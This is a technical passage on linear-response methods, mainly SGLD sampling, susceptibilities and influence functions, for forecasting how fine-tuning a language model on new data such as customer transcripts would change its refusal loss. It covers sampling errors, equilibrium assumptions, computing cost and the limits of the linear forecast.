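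In the flattest directions, only γ pulls the weights back. With the settings of the Pythia comparison, the effect of the starting point would take about 1,300 steps to fade under the update rule above, but each chain ran for only 500. By the last draw, the variance in those directions would have reached only about half its equilibrium value. The result would then depend partly on the chain's length, which is not part of the posterior's definition. Comparing several chains is a weak check on this, because they all start at w* and can agree before any of them has moved far enough.

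### Sampling errors

Estimating the covariance between the refusal loss and ΔL from a finite number of draws introduces sampling error. With 400 independent draws, the standard error is about half the covariance if the two quantities have a correlation of 0.1, and about 11 per cent of it if the correlation is 0.5. Successive SGLD draws resemble each other, so 400 of them give a less precise estimate than 400 independent ones. Wang and colleagues took 30 steps between draws, which reduces the resemblance. Adding more transcripts does not reduce the sampling error, because the company evaluates all of them on the same sampled weights.

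SGLD follows the posterior exactly only as its step size ε shrinks to zero. Wang and colleagues cite a proof by Vollmer and others that a constant step leaves a bias however long the chain runs. In the model with one weight, where L = w²/2, nβ = 300 and the true slope is 10, a chain with ε = 0.001 overshoots slightly at each step. Its variance is 8 per cent too large, and the forecast slope is 10.8. Above ε = 0.013, each step overshoots by more than the last and the chain diverges. In a network, the steepest direction sets this upper limit on ε, but the chain needs a large ε to explore the flat directions in reasonable time.

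**Minibatch noise.** Estimating the gradient from a minibatch adds noise beyond what the rule already includes. If the gradients of single examples in the one-weight model have a standard deviation of 1 and each minibatch has 16 examples, the extra noise at ε = 0.001 has 1.4 times the variance of the intended noise, and the forecast slope is 26 instead of 10. At ε = 0.0001, the forecast slope is 11.5. A smaller step helps because the variance of the intended noise is proportional to ε, while that of the minibatch noise is proportional to ε². However, a tenfold smaller step needs ten times as many steps to explore the same range of weights.

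A chain starts at w*, where the training loss is low, and the loss rises until the chain reaches equilibrium. If the early draws stay in the sample, many losses will appear to rise together simply because the chain was moving outwards. Experimenters therefore often discard these early draws, called the *burn-in*, and plot the loss to check whether it has levelled off. Kreer and colleagues discarded up to 150 steps in some experiments and none in others.

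A chain may also never level off. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, review the theorems that guarantee SGLD converges and find that they require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance. A deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, fails this condition because its squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, where N is the number of layers. Hitchcock and Hoogland also cite a proof that the algorithm diverges with exact gradients if the gradient grows faster than linearly.

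The one-weight model with L = w⁴ suggests how short chains can still work. At nβ = 300 and ε = 0.001, a step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it only if |w| exceeds about 1.8. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.14, so a chain will almost never get that far in a few thousand steps, although it eventually would if it ran forever. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling in real networks as unexplained, and consider the main open problem to be what determines the region a chain effectively explores.

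### The empirical loss in place of the population loss

Even a perfect sampler would draw from the posterior built from the n available examples, while the mixture theory concerns the whole data distribution. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, prove that the difference between the covariances in these two cases tends to zero in probability as nβ → ∞ and β → 0. The theorem covers models whose Hessian has no inverse. It requires a closed and bounded set of possible weights, a loss that is a real analytic function of the weights (one given by a power series around every point), and finite fourth moments for the loss and for the data shift. Under a further mild condition, the average error of the estimate also tends to zero.

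The one-weight model shows why β must shrink. If the gradients of single examples have a standard deviation of 1, the minimum of the empirical loss typically lies about 1/√n from the population minimum. The posterior's standard deviation is 1/√(nβ), so the distance between the minima is typically about √β times the posterior's standard deviation. At β = 1 the two are equally large. In the reward-model experiment, n = 74,508 and nβ = 300, so β is about 0.004 and the distance would be about 6 per cent of the posterior's standard deviation.

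If β is too small, the results describe more than the immediate neighbourhood of w*. Elliott and Murfet cite work by Ray, Avella Medina and Rush on models with well-rounded minima, for which the posterior stops approaching a Gaussian once β falls below about 1/√n. For 74,508 examples this threshold is 0.0037, only just below the value that Wang and colleagues used. Their network does not have well-rounded minima, so the threshold may not apply to it, but it gives some idea of how far an experimenter can lower β.

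The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so the company cannot use it to work out how large the error is for its own n and nβ. It also concerns the covariance, which is multiplied by −nβ to give the forecast slope. In the one-weight model, the covariance is −10/(nβ), which goes to zero as nβ grows. An estimate that was always twice the true value would still satisfy the theorem as stated, because its error would also go to zero, but the forecast slope would be 20 instead of 10. A guarantee for the slope would need the error in the covariance to shrink faster than 1/(nβ).

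Elliott and Murfet also do not address the bias of SGLD, and they restrict the weights to a bounded set, whereas the usual local posterior uses an unbounded Gaussian. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias of their estimates at finite n is poorly understood. Elliott and Murfet note in their primer that the formula for reweighting the examples one already has avoids the step from empirical to population loss. The formula still requires good samples.

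### A benchmark with known answers

To test how well samplers work near a minimum, Hitchcock and Hoogland used networks whose *local learning coefficient* (LLC) they knew. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within δ of the minimum loss shrinks roughly as δ raised to the power of the LLC. For the one-weight model, the LLC is 1/2 when L = w²/2 and 1/4 when L = w⁴. With more weights, it is half the number of weights if the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum, and lower if the minimum is flatter. A sampler estimates the LLC by subtracting the loss at the starting point from the average loss over its samples and multiplying the difference by nβ.

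Mathematicians have derived exact LLCs for deep linear networks. These networks compute only linear functions, but with two or more layers their minima have the kind of flat directions that make sampling difficult. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated networks in four sizes, from about 100,000 to 100 million weights, and started the samplers at the most degenerate minima. They also tested less degenerate minima, but only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating the exact LLC at those minima is too slow for larger networks. They compared five samplers at a range of step sizes, running one chain for each estimate.

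Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was about zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, varied less between runs and more often ranked networks in the right order. RMSPropSGLD divides the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with larger gradients get smaller steps, and adjusts the noise to match. Wang and colleagues used this variant for the reward model.

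Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima and was about right at the others, while the two adaptive samplers overestimated it at the less degenerate ones. A sampler tuned on one kind of minimum may therefore be biased on another, and nobody knows in advance which kind a trained language model has reached.

Hitchcock and Hoogland then applied the samplers to single attention heads in a small four-layer transformer language model. The model's true LLCs are unknown, so they could compare the samplers only on stability. Unlike plain SGLD, RMSPropSGLD gave consistent estimates throughout training. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed visibly by returning invalid numbers. Plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without warning, which would be more dangerous for a company relying on a forecast.

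The benchmark is a weaker test of covariance estimates than of LLC estimates. At a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, each direction adds 1/2 to the LLC, whatever its curvature, but the flattest directions count most in the covariance. In a network with a million weights, a sampler that failed to move along the 100 flattest directions would get the LLC wrong by only 0.01 per cent, but it could miss most of the covariance between the transcripts and the refusals. A benchmark for forecasting would need networks with known covariances, and deep linear networks could be a starting point.

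### Covariances and correlations

Examples whose losses fluctuate much more than others can dominate a table of raw covariances. Kreer and colleagues therefore also report correlations, dividing each covariance by the product of the two losses' standard deviations. Correlations lie between −1 and 1 and are easier to compare across examples. In Pythia-2.8B, they found the strongest correlations between related words, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three".

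Some sampling errors also don't show up in a correlation. In the one-weight model, minibatch noise widened the cloud of sampled weights, which raised the forecast slope from 10 to 26. The correlation between two losses that vary in proportion to w would be 1 with or without the noise. Stable correlations are therefore weak evidence that the size of a forecast is right.

The company needs to know the size of the predicted rise. In the four invented samples of the chat model, ΔL and the refusal loss have a correlation of −0.87. If the refusal loss had varied only a tenth as much, the correlation would be the same, but the predicted rise at h = 0.01 and nβ = 100 would be 0.00075 instead of 0.0075. To distinguish these cases, the company would need the standard deviations as well as the correlation.

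Correlations also can't be averaged the way susceptibilities can. In the earlier example, refund disputes had an average χ_z of 0.024 and order enquiries 0.002. If the losses on disputes fluctuated 12 times as widely as those on enquiries, both groups could have the same correlation with the refusal loss. A table of correlations would then give the company no reason to leave out the disputes, although they accounted for four fifths of the predicted effect.

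*Towards Spectroscopy* rescales its susceptibilities for a different reason. Its observables let one part of the network vary at a time, and the sampling leaves out an unknown factor for each part. Elliott and Murfet show that subtracting each part's mean susceptibility across examples and dividing by the standard deviation removes this factor exactly. The rescaled values keep the pattern of which examples affect a part more than others, but lose the overall strength of the effect. The company's refusal loss involves the whole network, so no such factor is missing and the company can keep the original units.

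### Computing cost

Kreer and colleagues compare the cost of their method with that of EK-FAC. For a network with d weights, n training examples and q queries, the amount of computation grows as follows:

- **Covariances from SGLD:** number of draws × (n + q) × d
- **EK-FAC, fitting the Hessian:** number of fitting examples × d, plus the cubes of the input and output widths of every layer
- **EK-FAC, scoring the examples:** n × q × d

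SGLD has no fitting stage, but every draw requires a pass over all the examples and queries. EK-FAC needs to be fitted only once, and the fit can be reused. Kreer and colleagues recommend EK-FAC when many queries share one fit, and SGLD when there are few queries or when the experimenter wants the influence of every token (a word or part of a word) on every other. SGLD gives all the token-level covariances from the same passes, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for each token.

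They timed sampling and EK-FAC on Pythia models of increasing size, using 400 training sequences, 18 queries and four A100 GPUs. For the largest models, sampling was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. Judging by the formulas, sampling was faster because it has no fitting step. With 2,000 draws, it needed about 836,000 passes over single sequences. EK-FAC had only 7,200 pairs of training sequences and queries to score, but it first had to fit its matrices on a million examples. For Pythia-2.8B, the fitted matrices took up 41 GiB of disk space.

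Sampling's speed advantage over EK-FAC partly reflects the hardware and settings used. EK-FAC ran out of memory until Kreer and colleagues switched on an option that moves some of the work to slower processors. Sampling might also have needed longer chains to reach equilibrium, as the calculation above suggests. On ResNet-9, which has about two million weights, EK-FAC was around five times faster. EK-FAC also worked well with its default settings, while searching for good values of sampling's γ, nβ and ε can take more compute than the final measurement.

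Wang and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on B200 processors to measure the susceptibilities of a reward model with nine billion weights. Most of the computation went into recording the loss on each of 74,508 training pairs at each of 400 draws. This took about 30 million evaluations, while the SGLD steps used only 192,000 pairs. Training the reward model took a single pass through the data, so if training on a pair takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it, the measurement took more than 100 times as much computation as the training run.

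The company could use much less computation, because it wants a forecast for a dataset, not for every example in a corpus. If it had a model of the same size and evaluated 2,000 texts (a mixture of transcripts, original data and refusals) at each of 400 draws, it would need about a twentieth of the computation that Wang and colleagues used, but still about six times as much as their training run. For a single candidate dataset, a trial fine-tuning run could well take less computation. The measurement makes more sense for comparing many candidates, provided the company chooses them all in advance or saves the sampled weights. At two bytes per weight, 400 copies of a nine-billion-weight model would take about 7 terabytes.

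## Where fine-tuning departs from equilibrium

Even a perfectly measured covariance describes a system at equilibrium, and a network during fine-tuning is usually not at equilibrium. The derivation compares two posteriors, one for the original data and one for the mixture. To apply the result to a training run, one has to assume that:

- the weights have a *stationary* distribution, which further training on the same data would leave unchanged;
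- this distribution has the Boltzmann form, exp(−nβL) times a prior;
- after the data change, training continues until the weights settle into a new distribution of the same form.

Ordinary fine-tuning plainly breaks the last assumption, because the company would train on its transcripts for a limited number of steps and then stop.

### The effect of stopping early

For a quadratic loss, we can calculate exactly what stopping early does. *Gradient flow* is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its running time t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 give t = 10. Take a direction in which the training loss has curvature λ and the loss difference ΔL has slope s. When a small share h of the data becomes transcripts, the weights start moving along this direction at speed −hs. As they leave the old minimum, the training loss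 pulls them back in proportion to the distance x they have covered:

dx/dt = −hs − λx

Starting from x = 0, the solution is

x(t) = −hs × (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

At full equilibrium, the last factor is 1/λ, as in the classical influence function. For the local posterior, it is 1/(λ + γ/(nβ)). The table compares the three for t = 10 and γ/(nβ) = 0.1.

| Curvature λ | Training for t = 10 | Full equilibrium | Local posterior |
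|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 100 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 10 | no limit | 10 |

Along the steepest direction, the run has effectively reached equilibrium. Along the direction with curvature 0.01, it has covered less than a tenth of the distance. Covering 95 per cent would take until t = 300, or 30,000 steps at the same learning rate. In the earlier example of two directions with equal slopes, the flat one therefore contributes only 9.5 times as much as the steep one to the actual change, not 100 times. An equilibrium forecast thus overestimates the change most in the flat directions, which are also the hardest to sample.

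### Using γ to imitate a short run

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin et al., 2024) derives the factor (1 − e^(−λt))/λ by following the steps of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the standard training method, which computes each gradient from a minibatch. The derivation treats the average gradient and curvature as constant over a stretch of training. The factor behaves much like 1/(λ + 1/t), which is the form used in the damped influence function with damping 1/t. The damping, which practitioners had to tune by hand, can therefore be interpreted as the inverse of the training time t.

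We can choose γ for the local posterior by the same reasoning. Since γ adds γ/(nβ) to every curvature, setting γ = nβ/t imitates a run of length t. The last column of the table uses γ = 30, which corresponds to nβ = 300 and t = 10.

The local posterior understates the movement in any single direction by at most 23 per cent. The percentage error in a forecast can be much larger, because the forecast sums contributions from many directions, and these may have opposite signs. Suppose the product of the slopes of φ and ΔL is 2.5 along a direction of curvature 0.2 and −1 along a direction of curvature 0.01. At t = 10, the weighted sum is 10.8 − 9.5 = 1.3 for fine-tuning. The local posterior gives 8.3 − 9.1 = −0.8, so it predicts a change of the wrong sign.

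The rule also gives the length of run that the published settings would imitate. The measurement on the nine-billion-weight reward model had γ/(nβ) = 167, which corresponds to t = 0.006, or 600 steps of plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.00001. For Pythia-2.8B, t would be about 0.29. These are only rough equivalents, because Adam and similar optimisers, like RMSPropSGLD, adjust the step for each weight separately, so the effective t differs between weights and a single γ cannot match them all.

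**Training on new data alone.** If the company leaves out its original data, the original loss no longer pulls the weights back, and the curvature in the finite-time factor is that of the transcript loss. Suppose that in one direction the original loss has curvature 100 and the transcript loss has curvature 0.01. At t = 10, the factor for the actual run is 9.5. The equilibrium factor is 0.01, and no positive γ can raise it. The forecast would understate the movement in this direction by a factor of about 950, even before counting the error from using a linear forecast at h = 1.

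This could matter a great deal for refusals. The original training may have constrained some refusal behaviour so tightly that it barely varies across the local posterior, while the transcripts contain nothing that would preserve it. Bae and colleagues describe a similar problem with influence functions when a network trains on one dataset and then another. Influence functions computed on the combined data assume that the final weights are optimal for both datasets, but the second stage may have made the network forget the first.

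SOURCE divides training into segments, each with its own average gradient and curvature. Along a given direction in weight space, the effect of a first-stage example shrinks by a factor of e^(−λt) during the second stage, where λ is the second stage's curvature in that direction and t is the training time in that stage. At t = 10, almost nothing remains along a direction of curvature 1, while about 90 per cent remains along one of curvature 0.01. If the transcript loss has high curvature in a direction that affects refusals, fine-tuning will largely overwrite what the original examples contributed there.

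### Very short runs and gradient similarity

When λt is much smaller than 1, the finite-time factor is simply t, whatever the curvature. The weights move by −t times the gradient of the transcript loss, g′, and the refusal loss changes by

−t × (g_φ · g′)

The dot product is large and positive when the same change of weights would lower both losses. GradSim gives this forecast, and so does a local posterior with γ/(nβ) far above all the curvatures, again with t = nβ/γ. In such a short run, it doesn't matter that the company left out its original data, because training ends before the curvature of either loss has any effect.

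A run is rarely this short in every direction. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, describes how gradient descent on the full dataset tends to increase the largest curvature until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate. In a direction with that curvature, λt reaches 2 after one step at the same learning rate. Minibatch noise usually keeps the largest curvature lower, and developers can fine-tune at a lower learning rate. Even so, a few steep directions may settle quickly while most have barely begun to.

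In the short-run limit, halving t halves both the side effect on refusals and the improvement on the transcripts, so stopping earlier doesn't make fine-tuning more selective. A related theorem by Awasthi and colleagues covers runs that fit a few examples completely. It gives a lower bound on the change in other predictions, and this bound grows with the square of the change on the fine-tuning examples. In their experiments, overlap between gradients predicted the side effects, but distance between inputs did not.

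They measure the average squared change in predictions, so increases and decreases cannot cancel. The company's average refusal loss, however, could stay the same even if the model became more likely to refuse some requests and less likely to refuse others. Their bound also weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, so it provides little information about a run on thousands of transcripts.

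### Whether the weights have settled before fine-tuning

The remaining assumptions are about the company's model before it is trained on any transcripts. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD with a constant learning rate as first moving towards a minimum and then bouncing around it with a stationary distribution. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025), this distribution balances a low average loss against a wide spread of weights, and a higher learning rate shifts the balance towards spread, as a higher temperature would. But developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, so the bouncing dies down and the model ends up near one point.

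A developer can check for stationarity during training by measuring two averages. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (Yaida, 2018) proved that in any stationary state of SGD, the average dot product of the weights and the loss gradient equals half the learning rate times the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. The proof does not assume Gaussian noise, a quadratic loss or a Boltzmann distribution. Yaida tested the paper's relations, including this one, on two image classifiers. Despite their name, they link quantities measured on the same data and do not predict how the network would respond to new data.

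Passing this check would not prove that the weights had settled, because the relation can also hold in a state that is not stationary. A stationary state also need not be unique. Yaida expects that at low learning rates there are many separate ones around different minima, and that the network's training history determines which one it reaches. This is compatible with a posterior confined to the neighbourhood of w*. But a classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss and no penalty on large weights may have no stationary distribution, because its weights can keep growing as its predictions become more confident.

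Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, find another way a network can fail to settle. They solve the training dynamics of linear regression under SGD in the limit of many weights and examples. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem holds when there are fewer weights than examples, but it fails when there are more weights than examples and no penalty on large weights, because the effect of a disturbance never fully dies away. In this second case, with α weights per example, a fraction (α − 1)/α of the effect is permanent, or half when there are twice as many weights as examples.

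In this model, (α − 1)/α is also the share of directions in weight space that no training example constrains. The training loss is flat along these directions, so a brief push shifts the weights permanently and a constant push keeps moving them, as in the last row of the table above. A penalty on large weights pulls them back, so the shift from a brief push fades. The Gaussian in a local posterior has the same effect, so the sampler has an equilibrium that unpenalized training may not have.

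Glasses also violate the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, but in a different way. They relax so slowly that their response depends on how long ago they formed, an effect physicists call *ageing*. The permanent memory in linear regression is simpler because it comes entirely from unconstrained directions, and it is not evidence that deep networks age like glasses.

Flat directions also mean that low noise and no noise can lead to different results. Noiseless gradient flow stays wherever it first reaches the floor of a flat valley, but even slight noise will spread the weights along the whole floor if training goes on forever. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes the general point that taking the noise to zero and the training time to infinity can give different results depending on the order. A posterior at high nβ therefore does not always describe a network well if its training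 ended with almost no noise.

### Whether SGD samples the posterior

SGLD samples the posterior because it adds noise of equal strength in all directions. SGD's noise comes from the choice of minibatch, so its strength depends on the data and the current weights. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that the Boltzmann form would require the covariance of the gradients to be constant and the same in every direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) points out that neither condition holds in neural networks. Their many flat directions can also trap SGD in places where a true posterior sampler would keep moving.

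Yaida objects to replacing SGD with a continuous random process, as many derivations of the Boltzmann form do. The learning rate multiplies the whole minibatch gradient, including its noise, so as the learning rate goes to zero, the noise shrinks too quickly to affect the limit, which is ordinary gradient flow. In SGLD, the added noise shrinks only with the square root of the step size, so it remains in the limit.

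According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, SGD's noise tends to be stronger in steeper directions. If its variance is exactly proportional to the curvature, then near a quadratic minimum the stronger pull back toward the minimum cancels the stronger noise, and the weights spread equally far in every direction. Samples from the posterior spread much further along flat directions. If the company computed covariances from losses recorded during ordinary SGD, it would get something close to gradient similarity instead of the equilibrium response.

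The equilibrium response would not change. Near a quadratic minimum, a change in the data moves the average weights by −hs/λ in each direction whether the minibatch noise is even, uneven or absent, because the noise averages to zero. In this example, SGD's own fluctuations do not satisfy the fluctuation–response relation, but a covariance from SGLD would still correctly forecast where SGD ends up after a long run. So showing that SGD does not sample the posterior is not enough to refute the forecast.

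The shape of the noise matters when the loss is not quadratic. In the earlier model with L = w⁴, the slope depended on how widely the weights were spread. The spread in the posterior depends on nβ, while the spread under SGD depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the differences between examples, so forecasts based on the two spreads may differ.

Uneven noise can also break *detailed balance*, the property that at equilibrium every movement is as frequent as its reverse. The weights can then circulate steadily even though their distribution no longer changes. Near a quadratic minimum with constant noise, this happens when the directions of strongest noise do not line up with the directions of curvature. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* reports that this circulation can persist in SGD after the loss has levelled off, so a model with a flat loss curve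 may still be out of equilibrium.

Physicists have a more general relation for systems away from equilibrium. *A Response Theory Probe for Learned Stochastic AI Simulators, Tested on Lorenz-63* (2026) explains that the response still equals a correlation in the undisturbed system, but one of the two correlated quantities depends on the stationary distribution, which, unlike a posterior, is generally unknown. *Exact finite-time fluctuation-response relations for Markov processes* (2026) extends exact relations to finite times for processes whose next step depends only on the current state. SGD with independently drawn minibatches is such a process, but forecasting how a large network will change would still require a practical way to estimate the quantities in these relations.

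Some evidence favours the Bayesian picture. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) estimates how often SGD reaches a particular function when training a network to zero error, and compares this with the function's posterior probability. The two correlate closely across several standard networks and datasets, with smaller differences that depend on the optimiser. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, for reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a version of the posterior restricted to the weights it can reach.

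*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strong claim, that training samples from the posterior, "likely false" for real networks, because even SGLD would take unrealistically long to explore the whole posterior and SGD's distribution departs from the posterior at small scales. The small-scale departure matters more for the forecast, which depends on the small region around w*. The 2020 comparison covers which functions SGD finds from random starting points but does not test how those functions respond to a change in data, and two very similar distributions can respond differently.

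Recent work still relies on the Bayesian picture of SGD. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats SGD as a sampler whose temperature rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size, assuming small batches and a gradient covariance that varies slowly. *Patterning* (2026), which chooses training data by inverting susceptibilities, assumes in a footnote that SGD finds solutions the posterior favours. For the company, this assumption is most plausible when fine-tuning stays where the loss is nearly quadratic, but the assumption also matters least there.

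### Random training without a Boltzmann distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) starts from the training procedure instead of the posterior. The initial weights and the minibatches are random, so training on a dataset draws one model from a distribution of possible models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues ask how this distribution changes when the dataset does. One of their answers uses *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the effect of reweighting an example through every training step. At each step, the curvature reduces the effect accumulated so far, and the example's gradient adds to the effect if the example is in the minibatch. If the curvature and the average gradient are constant, these contributions add up to the finite-time factor above.

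They prove that, in the long run, this effect converges to the classical influence function plus a part that lies in the flat directions and depends on the training history. The proof assumes that SGD approaches a set of local minima, with a learning rate that falls slowly enough for the total training time t to be unlimited. It also assumes that the non-zero curvatures stay above some positive value and that the reweighted example does not push the weights along flat directions. It does not require a Boltzmann distribution or a single minimum. In a separate theorem, they derive the influence function from Boltzmann distributions at low temperature.

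This gives the equilibrium response a better foundation than the claim that SGD samples a posterior, but it doesn't justify using that response for a short fine-tuning run, because the theorem concerns unlimited training time. New kinds of data could also break the condition on flat directions, for example if the transcripts push the weights in ways that the original data left unconstrained. In an experiment with a small regression network that predicted the strength of concrete, the unrolled and classical estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the part in the flat directions had little effect on predictions. A network this small is not a demanding test of a method meant for language models.

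Mlodozeniec and colleagues also found that, in a regression with one input, removing one example changed the average prediction at a test point only modestly but made the predictions of retrained models much more variable. Such a change matters to a company that will deploy a single model. The covariance formula can forecast a change in variance if φ² is used as a second observable, but this would be the variance of the posterior, which depends on nβ and γ, not the variance between training runs.

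Randomness also makes forecasts for single examples hard to test. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so a poor match between a forecast and one retrained model may be due only to noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore compare distributions over many runs.

Unrolled differentiation does not assume convergence, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes, but it needs a training run to follow, and the company wants its forecast before fine-tuning begins. The company could instead use the finite-time formula with the gradient and curvature of the transcript loss at w*. It would have to estimate the curvature, and the forecast would become less accurate as the run moved away from w*.

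### How reproducible a network's response is

In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (November 2026), Truong Xuan Khanh disturbs training and observes what happens next, without assuming equilibrium. The networks are small one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around to zero at 97. The disturbance triples the weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) for 200 steps.

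Khanh took 114 checkpoints (saved states of the network) from 20 runs and continued each one three times with the pulse and three times without. Each continuation with the pulse was paired with one without it that used the same minibatches, so the pulse was the only difference between them. The response was the difference in log test loss between the two, 500 steps after the checkpoint. The reliability of this response, meaning the share of its variance that came from differences between checkpoints rather than from the random continuation, was 0.934. It fell to 0.59 at 1,000 steps and 0.53 at 2,000, because the variation between continuations grew much faster than the differences between checkpoints.

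The experiment then tested whether fifteen measurements of each checkpoint's weights, internal representations and gradients could predict its future response. Within a run, they helped to predict which checkpoints would respond more strongly than that run's average. Finding a checkpoint in another run that would respond in the same way was harder. Adding the fifteen measurements to the weight norm and the losses reduced the mismatch by 16.1 per cent. But the improvement was at least as large in 30 per cent of control trials, which shuffled the part of the measurements that norm and loss could not predict. The gain is therefore no evidence that the measurements can match checkpoints across runs, although a control with an artificial signal showed that the test could miss weak effects.

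The experiment doesn't test the linear-response forecast, because the pulse disturbed the optimiser rather than the data and none of the fifteen measurements was a susceptibility. The checkpoints also came from before the networks first reached 95 per cent test accuracy, when they were still learning quickly and were probably far from any equilibrium. The experiment still gives the company a reason to repeat its trial runs. If fine-tuning behaved the same way, a single short run could give a fairly reliable response, but a longer run would have to be repeated several times before anyone could tell whether a forecast was wrong.

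### When the model generates its own training data

The derivation fits reinforcement learning less well because the model's outputs influence the data it learns from next. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, considers a learner that chooses between two options, observes a reward, updates and chooses again. Giving the first observation less weight changes the update, which can change the second choice and therefore the second observation. A method that keeps the later data fixed misses this effect. Rege gives an example in which the fixed-data estimate has the opposite sign to the true effect, and proves that knowing all the fixed-data effects is not generally enough to recover the true effect.

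The linear-response formula assumes that the probe distribution q′ does not depend on the weights, which is true of recorded transcripts. If the company rewarded the model for satisfying customers in live conversations, each change in the weights would also change the conversations, and the forecast would need another term for that change. Rege shows that logged data can supply the missing information when the learner affects future data only through its actions, the probabilities of those actions are known, and the log covers the actions that the altered learner would take. The company knows the language model's output probabilities, but it does not know how customers would react to replies the model has never given.

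## How large a data shift the linear forecast can bear

The fluctuation–response relation gives a slope at h = 0, but the company wants to add a finite share of transcripts, or to train on transcripts alone. How far it can trust the slope depends on how the posterior changes as h moves away from 0. The losses it has already recorded contain some, but not all, of the information it needs to judge this.

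### The second-order term

The derivation of the slope works at any mixture, not only at h = 0. At share h, the posterior average of φ changes at the rate −nβ Cov_h[φ, ΔL], where Cov_h is the covariance over the posterior for that mixture. The linear forecast assumes that this covariance keeps its starting value. Differentiating again shows how fast it changes and gives the expansion to second order:

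E_h[φ] ≈ E[φ] − nβh Cov[φ, ΔL] + ½(nβh)² κ₃(φ, ΔL, ΔL)

The new quantity, κ₃, is the *third joint cumulant*. It is the average, over the samples, of the deviation of φ from its mean times the squared deviation of ΔL from its mean. It is positive if φ tends to be high at weights where ΔL is far from its mean in either direction. Further derivatives involve higher cumulants, as Plummer (2026) points out in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* for changes in temperature.

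In the four invented samples of the chat model, only A and D have a ΔL that differs from the average, so κ₃ = (0.2 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.01)/4 = 0.00025. At nβ = 100 and h = 0.01, the second-order term adds about 0.0001 to the forecast rise of 0.0075 in the refusal loss. At h = 0.1, it adds 0.0125 to a rise of 0.075, an increase of about a sixth. The ratio of the second-order term to the linear term is proportional to h and reaches a tenth at h = 0.06. The company could compute this threshold from losses it already has and distrust forecasts for larger shifts.

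The one-weight model shows what happens beyond such a threshold. Its training loss is w²/2, its probe loss is 5(w − 1)², and nβ = 300. Since κ₃(w, ΔL, ΔL) is −180/(nβ)², the average weight is 10h − 90h² to second order in h. The exact average is 10h/(1 + 9h).

| h | Linear forecast | With the second-order term | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.092 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.526 |
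| 1 | 10 | −80 | 1 |

The extra term removes most of the error at h = 0.01, hardly helps at h = 0.1 and makes the forecast much worse at h = 1. Adding more terms would not help at h = 1, because the full series, 10h(1 − 9h + 81h² − …), converges only when h is below 1/9. So κ₃ is more useful for showing when the linear forecast is unreliable than for correcting it. Dividing the linear forecast by 1 + 9h, where 9h is the ratio of the two terms, would give the exact answer in this model, but only because the model has a single weight and quadratic losses. In a network, the ratio differs from one direction to another, so no single divisor would work.

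The estimate of κ₃ behind this warning is also noisy. With 1,000 independent draws from the one-weight posterior, its standard error is about 75 per cent, compared with about 4.5 per cent for the covariance. Reducing the standard error of κ₃ to 10 per cent would take about 56,000 draws, and Wang and colleagues used 400 for their reward model. A rough estimate can still rule out a large second-order term. At h = 0.01, where the linear forecast is 0.1, the 1,000 draws determine the second-order term to within about 0.013 (two standard errors).

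### Too few samples, or too much curvature

Reweighting the existing samples by exp(−nβhΔL) requires no linear approximation but, as with the four invented samples, fails once a few of them take nearly all the weight. How soon this happens depends on

s = nβh × (standard deviation of ΔL)

If ΔL has a Gaussian distribution, N reweighted samples are about as informative as e^(−s²) × N ordinary ones. The fraction e^(−s²) is 37 per cent at s = 1, under 2 per cent at s = 2, and about one in 8,000 at s = 3.

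In the one-weight model, s is about 1.7 at h = 0.01, so 1,000 draws are only as useful as about 50. At h = 0.1, s is 17 and no feasible number of draws would be enough. Yet the linear forecast at h = 0.01 is only 9 per cent too high. It assumes that the loss where the new posterior lies has the same shape as the loss near w*, so it needs no samples from that region.

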